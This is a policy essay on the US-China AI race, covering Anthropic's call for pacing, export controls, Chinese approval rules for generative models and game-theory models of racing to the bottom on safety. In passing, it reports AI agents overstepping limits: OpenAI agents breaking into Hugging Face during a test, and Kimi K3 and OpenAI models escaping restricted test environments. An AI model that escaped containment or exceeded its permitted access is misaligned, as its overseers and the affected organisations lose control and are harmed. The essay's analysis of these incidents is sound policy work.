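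The lead, measured in months, could also grow. Suppose that Anthropic moves at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates, and a Chinese developer moves at 1.2 times that earlier pace, which is METR's figure for Anthropic without help from its own AI. In six months, Anthropic would make 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the Chinese developer would make 7.2, so the gap would widen by almost five months' worth. The real difference is surely smaller, since Chinese researchers have good coding models too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related argument that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better methods and then to better models that help with the next round.

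A lead that grows by itself leaves the United States more room to slow down for safety later. But a rule that kept the newest model away from researchers would remove much of what is making the lead grow, even if following the rule took no compute.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what goes into research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a developer back relatively little. China is also short of chips and would have weaker American models to learn from.

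With the figures above, halving American research compute would reduce a nine-month lead to a little under six months even if China didn't slow down, which looks bearable. A ban on using AI for research is harder to assess, because by METR's estimate it could slow Anthropic by about 40% for as long as it lasted, a delay of nearly five months over a year. Whether the United States kept its lead would then depend heavily on how much China slowed down as well.

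In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building new models at full speed but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold, and perhaps to widen. If learning from American models saves Chinese labs about six months, and American labs hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The American labs can still use those models for research during the delay. They would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of those sales to go to Chinese competitors.

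The second scenario protects the lead so well because it doesn't slow research, but that also means it does little to reduce the dangers that worry Amodei most. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test. A longer wait before release would give testers more time with a finished model, but it wouldn't delay the development of the next one.

### If China depends less on American models

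Both scenarios look worse for the United States if Chinese progress is mostly homegrown. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain how good Chinese models are. Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. According to CFR, the White House says Moonshot used both distillation and banned American chips in Thailand. If distillation were worth only two months to China, then without distillation it would be about 8.5 months behind instead of 13, and it would need that long to pull ahead of American developers who had stopped.

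ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can make up for their lack of chips with better methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. American labs also learn from Chinese labs, which publish a lot. For example, anyone can use DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention. This seems the stronger argument, but it applies on average, and one unusually good Chinese idea could still gain Chinese labs several months before American labs adopted it.

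American labs have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. According to Hindustan Times, these measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. Based on its third-quarter sales, that would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter, many times what safety testing costs.

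The barriers may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through other countries. When a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see what it did, so a Chinese lab can still learn from its actions without seeing its reasoning.

If the barriers do hold, the American lead could grow. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that it could almost double without distillation. But ChinaTalk's argument would change too, because China would no longer be learning from American models. Delaying those models or holding back their release would no longer do much to slow China, so each month of delay would use up closer to a full month of the lead.

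### Export controls

Selling chips to China changes the compute ratio much more than safety spending does. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The right-hand column below uses the same rough conversion of 3.25 months per doubling.

| Policy on chips | American advantage in new compute | Lead it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, and no smuggling | 31-fold | 16 months |
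| Controls, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Sales of advanced chips to China | About 2-fold | 3 months |

These ratios are for newly added compute, so the lead would take several years to approach the figures in the table. Still, going from a 10-fold to a 2-fold advantage would eventually shorten the lead by about seven and a half months, around 80 times as much as a 2% rise in the cost of training would. Ending the smuggling would lengthen the lead by more than five months. Alexander notes that the government bureau responsible for stopping it has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts told him isn't enough.

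In December 2025 Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators not to allow sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). The administration approved the sales the next month. The exports that Alexander feared have still mostly not happened, in large part because China then blocked most imports to protect its own chip industry.

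The government has also begun to close a gap in the rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but let them rent the chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how strict the rule will be.

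According to IFP figures in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By the conversion above, losing all the rented compute would set China back by a little over a month, and losing both would set it back by almost three months. Some companies would be set back far more. VOA cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations who says the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by contrast, could fall back on large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies might also rent compute through middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

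Alexander argues that many people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell it chips. His main example is Sacks, who said that "every month counts" but pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. This criticism doesn't apply to people who oppose both safety rules and chip sales, but it does count against anyone who objects to losing three days of the lead through testing and would accept losing several months through exports.

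Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology, which fits Sacks' idea that winning means the world runs on American technology. Other supporters of sales say a shortage will push China to build its own chips or do more with fewer chips. Huang also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China can already build frontier AI, because it makes plenty of ordinary chips and has the electricity to run many of them together.

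The last reply is the weakest. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that ordinary chips include the ones in cars and washing machines, which can't train a frontier model. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The argument about self-sufficiency is harder to dismiss. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the new rules may speed up the move to Chinese chips and make it harder to reverse. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. Alexander answers that China is determined to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports this. He also argues that if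 a shortage of chips makes developers stronger, strict safety rules that left American labs with fewer chips should make them stronger too. He finds that nobody who claims shortages help developers accepts this conclusion.

Amodei wants tighter controls so that the United States can slow down and still stay ahead. Anthropic, which also gains commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, thinks tighter controls could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But a longer lead results in slower development only if somebody decides it is long enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

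## What China asks of its own developers and how it might respond

American safety rules would bind only American developers, as opponents of such rules in Washington point out, but Chinese developers already need a regulator's approval before they offer a generative model to the public. No American state requires this, and getting approval can take months. The Chinese regulator mostly checks for political and other forbidden content, however, and Beijing has only recently begun to write rules about AI escaping human control.

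### How a developer gets approval

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It goes roughly like this:

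1. The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company makes a second and much more demanding filing. It tests the model itself and submits a safety report, the user agreement, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data.
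3. The company gives the CAC's provincial office accounts on the unreleased model, so that officials can test it. Some lawyers said the CAC passes this work to outside agencies.
4. If the regulator doesn't like the model's behaviour, the company adjusts the model and the testing starts again.

A company can't formally fail, but it may have to repeat the last two steps for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies are stuck. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan says officials don't accept a registration until they are satisfied with the model, which makes registration work like a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for products aimed at the public.

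Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, estimates that the full filing takes three to six months. An app built on another developer's approved model needs only a simpler registration, which takes two to three months. A compliance firm has some reason to overstate the time, but even three months is three times as long as the voluntary review in Trump's June order.

The queue doesn't seem to have stopped many products. China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. It registered 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. In January and February 2026 it approved 48 more, or 24 a month, according to the same group's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

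The approval procedure also delays only a model's public release. While it waits, a developer can train its next model and use the current one for research, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch abroad first or sell to businesses instead. So China already requires the kind of delay that ChinaTalk expects to do little harm to a country's position in the race. It has nothing like Amodei's waiting period, which would delay research.

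### What the tests cover

The test questions follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions says such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators refer to them. A developer needs at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 types of risk. The standard sets a minimum for each type, which gives these totals:

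| Category | Types of risk | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy | 7 | 140 |
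| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, and the developer can spread the other 870 across the categories as it likes. It also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China.

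None of the 31 types covers helping to build biological weapons, hacking into computer systems or escaping human control. A developer could include such questions under national security, but the standard doesn't require it. The standard does tell developers to check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to monitor users' inputs for attacks. Both are useful for security, but neither tests what a malicious user could do with the model.

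The pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks, so a model could give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen one time in ten would be very dangerous.

Putting all 3,000 test questions to a model would cost only $300 at ten cents each. Staff cost more, since developers must update the questions every month and a library of at least 10,000 keywords every week. But the months of waiting probably burden developers more than either expense, and they can't shorten the wait much by spending more on tests.

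The American government does nearly the reverse. According to Carvao, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and they concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks. Companies agree to these tests voluntarily. Opponents are at least right that if Congress made them compulsory, American developers would have a duty that Chinese developers don't yet have.

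### Newer rules on loss of control

The standard's 2024 predecessor included an instruction for providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, according to ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The main requirements of the 2025 standard do not include this instruction. Chinese regulators have since addressed long-term risks again elsewhere, mostly because of AI agents.

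In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first.

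On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, China's National Technical Committee 260, a standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It updates versions from 2024 and 2025 and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control, which is close to Amodei's own worry. But the framework also calls innovation and development the first priority, and it makes recommendations instead of setting limits.

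The effect of these documents depends on what the mandatory standard requires. If developers must test whether agents can break out of their restricted environments, Chinese law will be stricter on this point than California's, which leaves the choice of tests to each developer. If the standard only requires good internal procedures, it may change little. CSET, which published an English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of that standard while Chinese companies compete hard and update their models quickly. China doesn't have a comprehensive AI law yet, though Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

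### How the labs behave

Chinese labs know the rules well because some of them, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, helped draft the 2025 standard. But a model could pass every test in it and still be dangerous. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. None of the 2025 standard's 31 risk types would have led a developer to look for this behaviour. One escape doesn't show how often it would happen, and OpenAI's models have done the same.

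People have also misused Chinese models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organisations. The agents included DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude, so the case doesn't show that Chinese safeguards are worse than American ones.

Weak restrictions can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. The drawback of open weights is that CAC approval gives the regulator much less influence over copies running elsewhere than over a company's own service.

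NDTV Profit also reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the idea of slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The number of releases suggests that approval isn't slowing the labs much. One reason may be that the 2025 standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update but doesn't mention new official tests.

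### Reactions to the call for pacing

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He sounded milder the next day, when he said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

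China's own proposals are mostly about who takes part and who benefits. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, its ambassador promoted a Global AI Governance Initiative and said China was helping other countries share in the benefits of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). These proposals would not limit how fast anyone builds frontier models. A UN agreement that did would need support from many governments and probably take years.

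In an editorial, the state-run China Daily called the American executives' appeal "a coordinated play" and accused them of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). But it also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed their planned talks on AI safety.

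The Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times, another state newspaper, were more hostile. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports their view that Amodei and Speaker Johnson are both protectionists. Johnson wants to keep the American lead by racing, and they think Amodei wants to keep it by getting everyone else to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow itself down.

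The charge of protectionism has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter chip controls on China as well as a slowdown. But the Chinese framework described the danger he fears in similar terms on the day the editorial appeared. Ma's prediction now looks wrong, since OpenAI paused training later that month and Anthropic has delayed its next model.

Experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December also rejected a general slowdown, but were more specific about what they would accept. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who runs an institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and the market should set the pace, but wanted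 to require companies to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If Xue is right, Gao's rule would be hard to apply without tests during training, and those tests could cause the kind of delay Gao wants to avoid.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", and that he didn't want to open American AI to China because America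 was so far ahead. He put the lead at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Before the next meeting between the United States and China, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). If Chinese regulators adopted tests for hacking or biological weapons, American and Chinese developers would face similar checks without a treaty.

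Trump announced after returning home that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these are or when negotiations will start. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

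Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that a person must be involved in any major military operation. He added that this was unrelated to the competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

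The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its status was unclear in early December. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A working channel would let Washington explain quickly. The channel wouldn't slow either country's developers.

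### What China might do if America slowed down

The evidence so far best supports the possibility that China would **carry on** as before. Its labs kept releasing models, and officials and experts rejected a general slowdown. But they were reacting to a proposal, as American developers had hardly slowed down in September. Most of the 16 models must also have been in preparation before Amodei published his essay. China could react differently to a real American slowdown of several months.

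**China could speed up.** An American pause would give Chinese labs a chance to catch up, and they have money to use it. Moonshot has raised funds at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. But the labs would want this money even without a pause, and a shortage of chips limits how much faster they could go. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. That gives China a reason to hurry, though a weaker one if the United States stopped building more dangerous models.

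If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, whatever Beijing wants, because they learn so much from American models. They could reject pacing in public, keep spending and still make slower progress. Chinese officials' statements are therefore poor evidence of whether this would happen.

China might match an American slowdown, but no Chinese official has offered to. Officials have said that AI must stay under human control, and some of their advisers would accept limits on systems that rewrite their own goals. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. If so, a shrinking lead could make an agreement harder to reach.

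Export controls may not rule out cooperation. Xi met Trump and called for coordination on AI risks three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November. But China gave up nothing by agreeing to talk, whereas a limit on training could leave it permanently behind the United States, which has far more chips. China would probably agree more readily to report incidents and compare testing methods, since neither would take its developers much time.

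## Why rivals may skimp on safety even when it is cheap

No American law makes AI companies slow down, and Chinese law delays only releases. For now, developers in both countries mostly decide for themselves how much time to spend on safety. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to model this choice. In many of their models, it depends heavily on how close the rivals are and how much each would mind losing the race.

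### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model, cited by many later papers, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

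A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader's capability is higher by D. The follower then compares two options:

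1. It can let the leader win. Its payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe win.
2. It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins, and its payoff is almost s − D.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. If the leader took any more precautions, the follower would cut corners and overtake it.

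### When the leader can afford complete safety

In the original model, complete safety always costs one unit of capability. A small extension, which isn't in the paper, lets the cost vary. Measure the lead D in months, and let k be the number of months that complete safety would take. To overtake, the follower now has to cut its safety to just under s − D/k, so the leader's choice becomes:

s = D ÷ (k × e), up to a maximum of 1

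With a lead of seven months, this gives:

| Time that complete safety takes | Leader's safety level, enmity 1 | Leader's safety level, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 |
| 7 months | 1 | 1 |
| 14 months | 0.5 | 1 |
| 24 months | 0.29 | 0.58 |

A safety level of 0.29 means a 71% chance of disaster. In this model, racing is compatible with complete safety if and only if k is at most D/e. At maximum enmity, the leader can spend its whole lead on safety but no more, which is what Amodei says about American companies and China. At lower enmity, the leader can spend more time on safety than the length of its lead, because the follower would rather lose than take dangerous risks to win.

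The formula helps explain why people who agree about the lead can disagree about safety. Alexander's 2% rise in training costs would use up about three days of the lead. A leader seven months ahead could easily give up three days if that were enough for complete safety, but tests only find dangers, and removing them could take far longer. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks researchers need much more time.

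If the race is very close, teams skimp on safety even when it takes little time. When two teams are tied, D is 0, so both choose no safety at all, however little time it would take. If complete safety takes three days, the leader is one day ahead and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only a third. The formula doesn't include the price in dollars, which matters only if paying it takes time.

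The formula also assumes that half the safety takes half the time. If a few weeks of work removed most of the danger, a leader with a short lead could be much safer than the table shows.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk for any number of teams under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities vary over a range twice as large as what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

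| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities affect who wins much more than precautions do. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

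A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, so greater openness between companies about their models can add danger. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), which models states racing to build a military technology, finds that openness can also help. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the race was safer when states knew each other's capabilities than when they knew only their own, unless a small lead made victory much more likely.

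Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in the 2013 model. For five teams that know everyone's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams to reduce enmity.

### When rivals might hold back

Fear of a shared disaster can make the race safer, because a team's enmity also depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be compared with losing. If a team thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as a rival's safe win, its enmity is 0.1. A leader seven months ahead could do safety work that takes 24 months whenever its rival thought a disaster at least 3.4 times as bad as losing.

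Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees. In Tan's model, a player that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival goes ahead. Because the harm is the same whether the player waits or goes ahead, only the prize affects its decision. Tan therefore expects the race to continue even if the possible disaster grows or a serious accident occurs, and proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize with the losers.

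In the 2013 model, unlike in Tan's, a player can lower the danger by holding back, because a follower must take more risk than the leader to overtake. An American company that expects a Chinese rival to release an equally dangerous AI model next month is closer to Tan's case. But if the rival couldn't build that AI model without copying an American one, the company would reduce the danger by waiting.

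Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and firms risk a disaster only when their best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

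If the risk per year is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, their equations give a simple test of whether slowing down is worthwhile. If racing would make both firms' profits grow by an extra 10 percentage points a year, they do better by slowing down together when racing carries more than a 10% annual risk of disaster. But each firm may still be tempted to get ahead while the other waits. The temptation is stronger if firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Here openness helps firms cooperate, and Amodei's embedded evaluators might provide some of it.

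A race can be more dangerous when one side is somewhat behind than when the two are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a follower may gamble on an unsafe technology if it is fairly capable and badly wants its rival not to win. It becomes more careful if it catches up. A follower that is far behind doesn't gamble, because it has little chance of winning. If they are right, export controls that left China desperate but still in contention could be more dangerous than controls that left it far behind.

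They also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state uses a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster because its most powerful system has a 20% risk. If researchers cut that 20% to 10%, the state might switch to the powerful system, doubling its risk from 5% to 10%.

### Speed limits and safety budgets

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also models spending on safety separately from time. It models a race between three labs and starts from a 75% chance of disaster, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so its comparisons are more useful than its percentages.

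| Rule | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No common rule, with 5% of compute going to safety | 75% |
| Every lab puts 25% of its compute into safety but still races | 53.6% |
| A common limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research | 4.1% |

The common limit lengthens the race from 18 months to 69, which gives safety research much more time. One lab that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. By the same reasoning, the White House accord wouldn't slow the race. Its audits may improve safety, but it has no penalties and no speed limit, so each lab still gains as much from going faster.

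Researchers disagree about whether a country should want fewer labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. But *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that extra competitors make players less reckless, although the most reckless one determines how much risk everyone takes. Companies may also have a selfish reason to wait, because they can learn from the experience of rivals that go first (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*).

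There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half but added to their risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

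Those last two findings are tentative because the researchers looked for them after the data had failed to support either of their planned hypotheses. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared disasters, though it does suggest that people copy a careless rival.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic's promises have changed much as these models would predict. Its original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

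The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says this hasn't happened yet. Its new commitments depend on its competitors, and the strictest ones apply only to models that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

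- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
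- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay if a careless competitor is close behind. In the 2013 model, a leader in that position takes the fewest precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, but it doesn't promise one.

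In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. If so, the damage could be serious, because in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

Anthropic has nevertheless accepted delays since it weakened the promise, and so has OpenAI, so companies will sometimes delay voluntarily. But these delays were short enough that a company with a lead of a few months could accept them and still be ahead. They don't show what it would do if safety work took a year.

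Companies seem more willing to keep promises that take little time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached one of its non-binding goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded. This work needs skilled staff and computing power, but a company can do it without stopping research.

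Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks the "Race to the Top" can counteract it. In the formula above, k would fall if companies published safety methods that others could use, or if a reputation for safety helped them recruit better researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's original policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. That is good evidence that companies copy each other's documents, but weaker evidence that they would copy a long delay.

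### Rivals at home and abroad

In the 2013 model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, but an American company may feel differently about American and Chinese rivals, and its lead over each will differ. Under the extended formula, the company can spend D/e months on safety before a particular rival would want to overtake it, and its limit is the lowest of these figures. The leads and enmities below are invented for illustration.

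| Rival | Lead | Enmity | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bitter American competitor | 1 month | 0.5 | 2 months |
| A friendlier American competitor | 1 month | 0.1 | 10 months |
| A Chinese developer | 7 months | 1 | 7 months |

With a bitter competitor at home, the leading company can spend only two months on safety, although the race with China would allow seven. A law that slowed every American company equally could let it use all seven, which is a good reason for even people who mainly fear China to support one. But if the American companies are on friendly terms, the race with China already sets the limit, and the law would give them no extra time.

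The model also leaves out people outside the race. A disaster hurts every team, but the teams don't count the harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they counted that harm.

The model also holds capabilities fixed, whereas Chinese developers learn from American AI systems. A Chinese developer that dropped all its precautions might still be unable to overtake the American leader without a better system to copy, which would give the leader more time than the formula allows. But the leader may not know how far ahead it is. If it thinks it is seven months ahead but a Chinese lab has an unreleased system only three months behind, it has four months less for safety than it thinks.
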